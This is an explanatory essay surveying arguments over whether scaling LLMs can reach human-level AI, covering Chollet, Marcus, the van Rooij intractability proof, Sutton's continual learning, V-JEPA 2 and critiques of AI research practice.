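The Frostbite comparison treats fast learning as a sign of intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet turned that idea into a definition. As Bakshi summarises it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it has become. Efficiency is judged relative to what the system already knew and how much experience it had, so if two systems reach the same score on the same task, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less knowledge and practised less.

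On this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it without making the system better at learning. A table that listed the right answer to every question in an exam would get full marks but could learn nothing. More realistically, a developer can train a system on so many variants of a task that almost every test case resembles one it has seen. The resulting skill is real and may be very useful, but it mainly reflects the training data. Testing the ability to learn requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for, and Chollet designed the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for that purpose.

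Under Chollet's definition, though, the Frostbite result seems weaker evidence against the DQN. The DQN needed almost 500 times as much play as the gamer, but it started with almost no prior knowledge, and nobody knows how many hours to add to the gamer's total for what people learn in childhood, such as how objects fall. The comparison is harder still for LLMs. They are pre-trained on far more text than anyone could read, and under Chollet's definition all of it counts against them, whether as experience or prior knowledge. A fair comparison would also count whatever evolution has put into the brain against people, but nobody can express that as a quantity of text.

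This definition also differs from what most people mean by human-level AI, which depends on what a system can do. A company can train a model once on a very large amount of data and then copy it cheaply, so a very inefficient learner might still do most jobs. Efficiency matters most where data are scarce or the task is new, as in much scientific research and most people's first week at a job.

### Marcus's hybrid

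Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised purely neural approaches since at least 1998 and wants to combine neural networks with symbols. A symbol is like the x in "x + 0 = x", a rule that applies to whatever x stands for, including numbers nobody has written down. A network that learns from examples isn't guaranteed to generalise this way, and may do well on cases similar to its examples but badly on less similar ones. But networks can handle photographs and speech, where hand-written rules did poorly. Neurosymbolic AI is meant to combine the benefits of both.

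Marcus also wants explicit world models. A conventional chess program has a very simple one, a list of which piece stands on which square. It updates the list after each move and checks every new move against it, so it can't move a piece that is no longer on the board. An LLM that plays from a written list of moves has no such record unless it has learned to keep one in its network, and it can lose track of where the pieces are.

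In its latest form, as Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises a 2026 interview, the argument is that LLMs won't reach AGI without symbolic techniques, and that adding these won't be enough. Researchers would still need better ways to construct world models, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to derive structured representations from raw data. Marcus looks to the study of people for help with this. Marcus, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, grants that the Wright brothers didn't mimic birds but says they learned something from how birds control their flight. (A textbook that Lake and colleagues quote uses the same brothers to make the opposite point, that artificial flight succeeded once people stopped imitating birds.)

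Yuan Cao's plan for language models with explicit, revisable concepts is similar. An ordinary LLM has no obvious place to correct its concept of, say, a lease. If the concept were explicit, a person or the system itself could correct it without changing anything else.

The difficulty is where the concepts come from. If people write them, they face the problem MYCIN's developers had in putting experts' knowledge into words. If the system learns them, learning still accounts for most of the work, and the demand for built-in structure becomes only a view about what form the learned knowledge should take. Marcus concedes this gap in his own list, where he says that nobody can yet derive structured representations from raw data well.

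### Do LLMs with tools already count?

A supporter of scaling could reply that the combination already exists. A programming language consists of explicit symbols and exact rules, so an LLM that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic system to calculate. An LLM can also write a proof in a formal language and use another symbolic system, a proof checker, to verify it. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

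Marcus agrees about the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. In the 2026 interview, he cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example of companies quietly adopting symbolic methods while publicly maintaining that scaling will be enough. He made much the same point about Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a 2025 essay, which Simanaitis (2025) quotes in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*.

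He is right that these systems are hybrids, and they are evidence against the view that a bare network can do everything. They are much weaker evidence that AI needs the structure of cognition. Programming languages and proof checkers are not models of how people think, and nobody had to study infants to connect them to an LLM. They also don't supply the world model that Marcus asks for. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of an actual kitchen.

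Whether a network could acquire the rest by itself is largely a question about learning. Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert, and finds that a surprising number are about learnability. For instance, a large enough network could in principle represent a world model, so the doubt must be about whether it can learn one from a feasible amount of data.

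### A proof that learning cannot do it

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have settled that doubt with a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on data. Ingenia can draw as many error-free samples of human behaviour as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

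The formal version writes each situation s as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a margin above chance. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. Suppose 4 of 16 possible behaviours are appropriate, so chance is 25%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup>, a program that gets 25.01% right counts as a success. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some small probability. The task is deliberately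 easy, because if it is hopeless, the real one should be too.

"Hopeless" here means intractable, meaning that no method solves the problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof relies on the difficulty of an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues take this problem to be intractable, based on a result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

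Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh strings. After repeating this enough times, one would answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beat chance, and "chance" otherwise. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so Ingenia can't have a fast method.

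Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only to people who don't test it hard enough. They would prefer researchers to stop trying to build a mind and use computational ideas to examine theories of the mind instead. Their conclusion doesn't support Marcus, since they argue that assembling a mind from separately made parts would also be intractable.

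### Whose behaviour?

The proof has a gap, which Guerzhoy (2024) identified in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution that the samples come from. D is human behaviour when they set up Ingenia's problem, but it is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently when they apply Ingenia's method to the puzzle. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings, in which case the contradiction doesn't arise.

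The appendix to their paper closes the gap in the proof by requiring the method to learn "regardless of the distribution", but the proof is then no longer about people. It shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, and computer scientists have accepted something similar since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the unrepaired argument would rule out learning tasks that networks can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no network can learn to label them, although networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

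Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules, and the scenes they look at have a lot of regular structure. Learners fail on patterns such as the output of cryptographic functions, which people design to be hard to reverse. Van Rooij and colleagues say that because Ingenia has perfect data, their result is a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, but a method that has to handle every distribution faces a harder task in that respect than one that only has to handle people.

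A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour itself contains something as hard as the general case. One candidate is people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble their input. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

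So the proof doesn't establish its main claim. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and whether human-like behaviour can feasibly be learned from data remains open. Even the narrower result depends on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. In the later paper, Guerzhoy adds that anyone who thinks no feasible physical process can produce human-level language has to explain how the Earth produced people. This objection is stronger against the claim that making minds is infeasible in general than against the claim about Ingenia, because evolution didn't copy samples of human behaviour.

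The part of the theorem that holds bears on the older argument between Lake's group and DeepMind. If no fast method can learn everything, then any fast method that learns what people learn must start with assumptions that suit the human world. Lake and colleagues would look for those assumptions in objects, agents and causes, and Botvinick and colleagues in something much more general, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either view.

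## The case that a new way of learning is needed

Botvinick and colleagues expected learning to supply most of what Lake's group wanted to build in. Another group of researchers agrees, but thinks LLM training is the wrong kind of learning to scale. Its best-known member is Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that supporters of scaling often quote. In 2025 he explained the disagreement to Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say, but Sutton thinks an intelligent system has to learn from the results of its own actions to predict what will happen.

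### Learning from experience

In Sutton's picture, an agent repeatedly senses its surroundings, acts and receives a reward throughout its life. The agent has four parts. Perception identifies its current situation, and a policy chooses an action. A transition model predicts what the action will lead to. A value function estimates how well things are going in the long run, which matters because rewards can be rare. For example, founding a company may take ten years to pay off, but a founder who signs a first big customer immediately thinks success is more likely, and that rise in the estimate rewards the steps that led to it. Sutton helped invent temporal-difference learning, the method behind this.

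Pre-training has no such loop. The model predicts text that other people wrote, so it gets no feedback on what its own words would have caused, and nothing in the process makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel objected that developers now add RL, and that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a program can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

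This reply is a partial concession. The complaint about goals is fair for pre-training, but RL supplies the kind of reward that Sutton asks for. The remaining objections are that people choose the tasks and rewards, and that the model stops learning before anyone uses it.

Sutton thinks the second point is fatal because of the "big world hypothesis". Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, summarises a talk on it by Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave in all of it. One argument for this is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends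 on where the agent is. For example, new employees become useful by learning what their clients like and how their company works, which nobody could have put into a training set in advance.

Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, and in 2026 they set out its plans in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton called synthetic data, which developers generate because human text is limited, "a big mistake". Such data describe a much smaller world than the real one, and somebody has to decide which data are good. Javed gave the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. A company would have to hire experts who understood the problem before it could make synthetic data for the drone, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

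The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulators against real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own. This is a good argument about cost, but it also implies that synthetic data works where people can afford the engineers, so the word "mistake" seems too strong.

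### Both kinds of example

Sutton now considers LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. A general learning method used enormous amounts of computation to master language, which he calls an amazing scientific breakthrough. But LLMs learn from human knowledge, and the internet is finite. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as AlphaZero overtook programs that had relied on human knowledge of Go.

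Patel asked why nobody should start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to people with more scalable methods. This generalisation comes mostly from fields such as Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself and its mistakes have almost no consequences. In medicine, an agent that started without human knowledge would have to make its early mistakes on patients.

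### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continual learning means learning that goes on while a system is in use. The naive approach is to keep training the network on whatever comes in, and this goes wrong in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples ruins performance on old ones. The other is loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-authored, demonstrated the second problem and offered a remedy.

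Their main test used ImageNet. Each task was to tell two of its 1,000 categories apart, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. A network trained on 1,200 pictures for one task, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to the next pair. The tasks don't get harder, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning. Standard networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as badly as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

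The same thing happened more dramatically to a simulated ant that learned to walk by a standard reinforcement learning method. It improved for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although nothing in its environment had changed. Most of the units in the failing networks had stopped responding to any input.

The remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of useless units. For each unit, the program keeps a running score u of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

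new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

Here h is the unit's current output and the w's are the strengths of its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing connections of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, whose sizes add up to 0.6 when signs are ignored, contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that moment. Every so often the program resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. A new unit would have the lowest score, so the program protects it for its first hundred or thousand updates. Replacement is rare. In one experiment the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

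Continual backpropagation worked on every problem in the study. In a test that added new picture categories five at a time until there were 100, an ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all of them. Continual backpropagation removed this deficit. Simpler methods also helped, especially a standard penalty on large connection strengths.

It is unclear how far these results apply to LLMs. The networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much. On one problem, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The experiments also measured plasticity rather than forgetting; in the 100-category test, the network kept training on the old categories. Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that forgetting is "totally curable", but his cure also includes a separate learning speed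 for each connection, so that most connections barely change when a new example arrives. The network would have to learn those speeds too, and Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to get them. Nobody has yet shown this working at the scale of an LLM.

### LeCun's abstract predictions

Yann LeCun also wants systems that predict what will happen, but thinks they can learn to do this mostly by watching. Video is full of details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the scene, which can leave out such details.

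Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project that included LeCun, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. A network called the encoder turns a video clip into lists of numbers, the summary. The program hides parts of the clip, and a second network, the predictor, has to work out the summary of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Training reduces this error:

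error = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

In this formula, x is the clip with parts missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, because its parameters are a running average of E's. If training could adjust both sides freely, the easiest way to make the error zero would be to give every clip the same summary, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, training directly adjusts only E and P.

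Watching video doesn't teach the model what its own actions would do, so the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor takes the current summary and a proposed movement and predicts the summary a quarter of a second later.

To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The program tries 800 random movements in the model and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the summary of the goal picture. It then tries 800 more like them, and does this ten times. The robot makes the best movement, looks again and repeats the process. The team compared it with Octo, a model that had learned by imitating recorded robot movements, on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Each figure is the average of ten attempts in each laboratory.

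| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, tests LeCun's idea more directly. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, but it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it. This is the result LeCun would predict, but the V-JEPA 2 team ran both systems. They said nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so its makers might have got better results from it.

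The robot also needed a lot of help. The team tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For picking up and placing, a person supplied three pictures of the object (in the gripper, near its destination and in place) because the model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. Even 16 seconds is slow for one movement of at most 13 centimetres. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) also notes how demanding this repeated search is.

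In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said, with some hesitation, that the field had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. V-JEPA 2 does this, and *RoboJEPA* (2026), which describes a newer robot model built on a frozen V-JEPA encoder, lists other examples going back to 2017. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, holds up better. Someone planning a trip to another city thinks about intermediate steps such as getting to the airport, not about the next quarter of a second. For the V-JEPA 2 robot, people chose the intermediate steps.

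LeCun objects to what LLMs predict, not to scaling in general, and his own approach also uses scaling. Assran and colleagues raised their encoder's average score on six recognition tests by four points, to 88.2%, by using more video, a larger network, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips. They also connected the encoder to an LLM, and the combination answered questions about videos very well for its size.

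In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) try to combine LeCun's approach, learning by observation, with Sutton's, learning by action. Learning by observation copes well with huge amounts of data but has trouble telling causes from coincidences, while learning by action can discover causes but needs a great many attempts. A toddler with a new toy switches between the two, sometimes copying another child and sometimes banging the toy about. In AI, engineers make such decisions when they choose the data and the order of training, so learning is "outsourced" to them. Dupoux and colleagues would give the system a controller to make these decisions, and would use a process like evolution to find a good starting point for it. They describe this as a high-level roadmap.

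### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry special weight because he did as much as anyone to make scaling work, as a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because a known recipe made it a safe investment. But the data for pre-training will run out, and Sutskever thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but doesn't believe it would transform everything. He therefore thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

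His main evidence is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more. This might explain why the models of 2025 did well on hard tests but, when a user asked them to fix a bug, could introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. That example will date quickly, but the argument about practice applies to any skill for which developers can produce unlimited exercises.

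Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't assess them. He argues that finding it needn't take the largest computers. The experiments that introduced the transformer used at most 64 chips from 2017, equivalent to about two of today's. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a milder view and has estimated that one or two big ideas may still be missing. If an idea on the scale of the transformer counts as one of these, his view is compatible with much further scaling.

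### A child's words and a model's

The strongest evidence for this position is how little data people need. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Amodei says models are pre-trained on "trillions of tokens". A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens come to roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times what the child hears. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would be 75,000 times what the child hears.

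Part of the gap comes from wasteful methods. The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one track allows fewer than 100 million words and another fewer than 10 million. The first round, in 2023, tested models from more than 30 teams on grammar, practical language tasks and generalization. The winners, which shared an improved network design, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The models they beat are now at least three years old, and the winners are not capable enough to give useful legal advice. But the result suggests that a child-sized sample contains much of what a model needs to learn grammar, and that models trained on trillions of words use them mostly to learn other things.

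The ratio of words LLMs train on to words children hear exaggerates the difference between them. LLMs learn law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages along with English, which no child does. Children also see, touch and drop things and ask questions, and a word count leaves that out.

The gap proves that better learning is physically possible, since people do it, but not that AI has to learn that way to match people at most tasks. Even an inefficient learner is easy to copy once trained. Sutton makes a similar point about his own agents, expecting people to copy an experienced one instead of training each from scratch, and then to let the copy go on learning.

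### Evolution, context and weights

In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argues that comparing an LLM's training with a child's learning leaves out what evolution did before the child was born. An LLM starts from random numbers, whereas a baby is born with brain regions already connected to the right inputs and outputs. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and childhood learning, since it has to do some of the work of both.

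Sutskever had considered this explanation a few months earlier and thought it covered only some skills. Evolution may well have prepared people to see and move, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it, and people learn both programming and mathematics from far fewer examples than models do. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, not just better starting knowledge. This seems right, but evolution could also have produced that method. If so, something like Amodei's long and expensive search might be one way to find it.

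Amodei's second reply is that trained models already learn quickly. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and models adapt to this text without any change to their parameters. A context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks broad training plus learning in context may be enough for his "country of geniuses", or at least for most of it. A new programmer might need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can read it. Patel answered that code is unusual because it is written down. A video editor who has worked with someone for six months has learned a great deal that isn't in any document.

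Sutton would probably repeat his earlier point that LLMs have to put new information in context because they can't put it anywhere else, whereas in a system that learned continually, "it just goes into the weights", meaning its parameters. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet. To do this, they have to replace something that had been true for 20 years and that all their walking depended on. A long context can give a model the information that the world has changed, but it is much less clear whether the model can use it to rebuild a skill from the bottom up. Many office jobs may not require that.

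Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mainly of memory and of training on texts as long as those the model will later process. If he is right, the practical difference between context and weights will shrink. A fair test would be whether an AI that has worked alongside someone for six months could do the job of Patel's human video editor. Amodei guessed, at about even odds, that AI would pass within one to three years.

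The leading chatbots of 2026 still keep their weights fixed while people use them. They may save notes about a user and later read them back into the context. Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". One partial exception is Tab, Cursor's model for completing code. Cursor updates Tab with data from its users, and Javed accepts this as continual learning. But as he understands it, Cursor pools data from a very large number of people into one update for everyone, which avoids the damage done by updating on single examples. A programmer can't teach Tab a personal habit this way, because other users' data outweighs theirs. Amodei said that Anthropic was working on models that learn on the job, and saw a good chance of success by early 2028.

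## The case for more self-criticism, openness and humility

Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether today's models lack something basic. Some critics are more concerned with how the field conducts this argument than with who is right. They think AI researchers claim too much, check too little and ignore other disciplines.

This view concerns how to do research and doesn't commit anyone to a position on scaling. Its supporters want researchers to admit how little they know about intelligence, the field to keep pursuing rival approaches, and laboratories to publish enough for others to check their work. People use "openness" for both of the last two, although a company can easily do one without the other, as Sutskever's does by pursuing a rival approach in secret.

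### Calling a program UNDERSTAND

The oldest complaint is about the names programmers give their code. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for a label that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may well be the first person fooled. McDermott proposed renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood something.

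The test also works on the vocabulary both sides use today. Developers call a model that writes out intermediate steps a "reasoning" model. Under a neutral name, the finding is that the model produces extra text and then answers more accurately. That is a real result, but it doesn't establish whether the text shows how the model got its answer. LeCun's side uses the grand name "world model" for a network that predicts what a robot's camera will see a quarter of a second later.

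McDermott ended by saying that most people in AI worked responsibly and that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults, so he wasn't calling AI a fraud.

Agre (1997), a former doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory, found a deeper problem in the same vocabulary. AI researchers gave "planning" an exact technical meaning, roughly working out a list of steps in advance and then running it like a program, but they also used the word for any order in what people do. So when Agre suggested that people get through most of an ordinary day without planning, his colleagues thought he was denying that behaviour had any order. He thought the idea that knowledge is a model of the world was also used so loosely that nobody could meaningfully disagree with it. Colleagues also told critics to build a system that worked better. Agre thought this kept good criticism from being published, because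 a critic may see what is wrong with an idea long before anyone can build an alternative.

Agre wanted a "critical technical practice". *Critical Technical Practice and Democracy* (2017) quotes a definition in which "critical reflection upon the practice is part of the practice itself". This means that a critic who thinks a project rests on a mistaken idea about people should work out what practical trouble the mistake ought to cause, then look for that trouble in the results. Finding it suggests what to rethink next. Agre applied this method to his own work. He and David Chapman had built Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of planning. He later concluded that Pengi still relied on one of the assumptions he was attacking, because it had a view of the whole game from above and no real location in it.

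Agre's method has a flaw that favors critics. If the predicted trouble doesn't appear, he suggests asking why people have overlooked it, but he doesn't discuss the possibility that the criticism was wrong. A critic of LLMs who followed his advice exactly would never have to abandon the criticism. His proposal still has supporters, such as Masis (2025), whose *Making AI Philosophical Again* returns to Agre's idea that AI is a kind of philosophy done in mathematics, shaped by metaphors that could have been different.

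### Mitchell's four fallacies

AI has gone through several cycles of optimism and disappointment. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) attributes these cycles partly to four mistaken assumptions.

- Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. People described Deep Blue and GPT-3 as steps of this kind. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
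- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. Charades, which people play at parties, was far beyond any AI in 2021.
- A human word for what a machine does is harmless shorthand. This is McDermott's complaint, which Mitchell extends to benchmarks. A machine can beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset by using statistical shortcuts in the questions.
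- Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell's example is a 2020 report which concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Moravec's estimate from the retina makes the same assumption, and neither includes a body.

The point about benchmarks has held up well. The point about first steps is logically correct, but a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. GPT-3 turned out to be a much better first step than the monkey's, since later models of the same general kind write software and prove theorems.

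The last item, whether intelligence needs a body, is an open dispute in cognitive science, not really a fallacy. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends heavily on the body, but other kinds of mind might work differently. Calling the opposing view a fallacy is less humble than the rest of the paper, which ends with a list of open questions and a plea for a better vocabulary.

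### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

Mitchell also recalls that in 1977 the AI researcher Terry Winograd compared the field to medieval alchemy. He meant it fairly kindly. Alchemists mixed substances to see what would happen, and their experience later gave chemistry its data.

Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, made the same comparison in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, where he and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper. He said machine learning had become alchemy because it relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people barely understood.

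LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering almost always comes before theory. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics (an example that Patel's Believer also uses). He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't study a complicated one until it matters in practice. He added that the demand for theory had already done damage once, when researchers abandoned neural networks that worked for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He thought that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, he should work on it instead of complaining. Agre's colleagues had told him much the same in the 1980s.

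Rahimi and Recht replied to the general reaction in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wanted "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", meaning controlled experiments like those in physics, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. Their best example concerns gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Developers adjust a network's design until gradient descent works on it. A procedure that reduces training error faster may then do worse on new cases, because the network was selected to suit gradient descent. So the success of a combination doesn't show which part is responsible. According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked.

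They also corrected one of their own examples. A failure they had presented on stage as a sign of unstable methods came from a software bug, which rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and made the program divide by zero. They said they weren't asking the field to slow down, unlike people who want a pause in AI development.

LeCun's history is a good answer to anyone who demands theory first, but Rahimi and Recht didn't demand that. People who study scaling have come closest to doing what the two did ask for. Hoffmann's team, for example, ran controlled experiments and then built Chinchilla to test what the experiments implied. Such experiments still don't explain why networks learn as well as they do, and the argument continues. In 2024 Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, gave a keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

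### The charge of hubris

In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, chat and robot control. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, tweeted that the game was over and that everything was now about scale.

Marcus responded with an essay on what he called "Alt Intelligence", the use of huge amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence. He said there was nothing wrong with pursuing it, since nobody knew how to build a system as flexible as a person. He objected to the hubris of leading researchers who ignored or even ridiculed linguistics, psychology, anthropology and philosophy. De Freitas had listed the work that remained, such as more efficient models, smarter memory and more kinds of data, and Marcus found that almost nothing on the list came from the study of minds. He asked for a field "open-minded enough to work in multiple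 directions".

Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, made a more general point about the same tweet. Climbers often mistake a lower peak for the summit. Similarly, people in the 1950s thought that translating Russian into English would take little more than a dictionary and some stock phrases. Henney concludes that we should be suspicious when a complex problem in an unfamiliar area looks simple, and shouldn't assume that a solution to one small part of it will generalise. Growth also tends to require reorganisation. For example, a small business that runs on spreadsheets could not grow to the size of Amazon just by making the spreadsheets bigger.

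De Freitas's tweet deserved some of Marcus's criticism, since Gato was nowhere near human-level AI. But Marcus made confident claims of his own. He wrote that no current AI was remotely close to reading an arbitrary text well enough to model what the speaker meant and wanted. GPT-4 came out the following year, and its results on tests of intuitive psychology count against that claim. He also called it "sheer hubris" to think that AGI was possible without learning something from how humans reason. That may be true, but nobody has built AGI, and Marcus was no better placed than de Freitas to predict what it would require.

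### Has research become narrower?

Counting papers by topic can partly show whether the field neglects rival approaches. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI preprints by topic and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. It also concentrated on the deep learning methods that need the most data and computation.

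They explain why this can happen even if nobody wants it. Money spent on a popular method produces software, chips and trained people, which make the method more attractive to the next researcher. Luck also matters. Deep learning, for example, benefited from graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Everyone benefits from keeping an alternative alive, but the burden falls on the people who work on it. In one economic model they discuss, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from more variety.

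Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the longest recent series in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They measured how much the words and technical terms in pairs of papers differed, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (none). From 2015 to 2025, the average difference hardly changed in physics or mathematics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, which they attribute to more of the field's work focusing on deep learning and generative AI.

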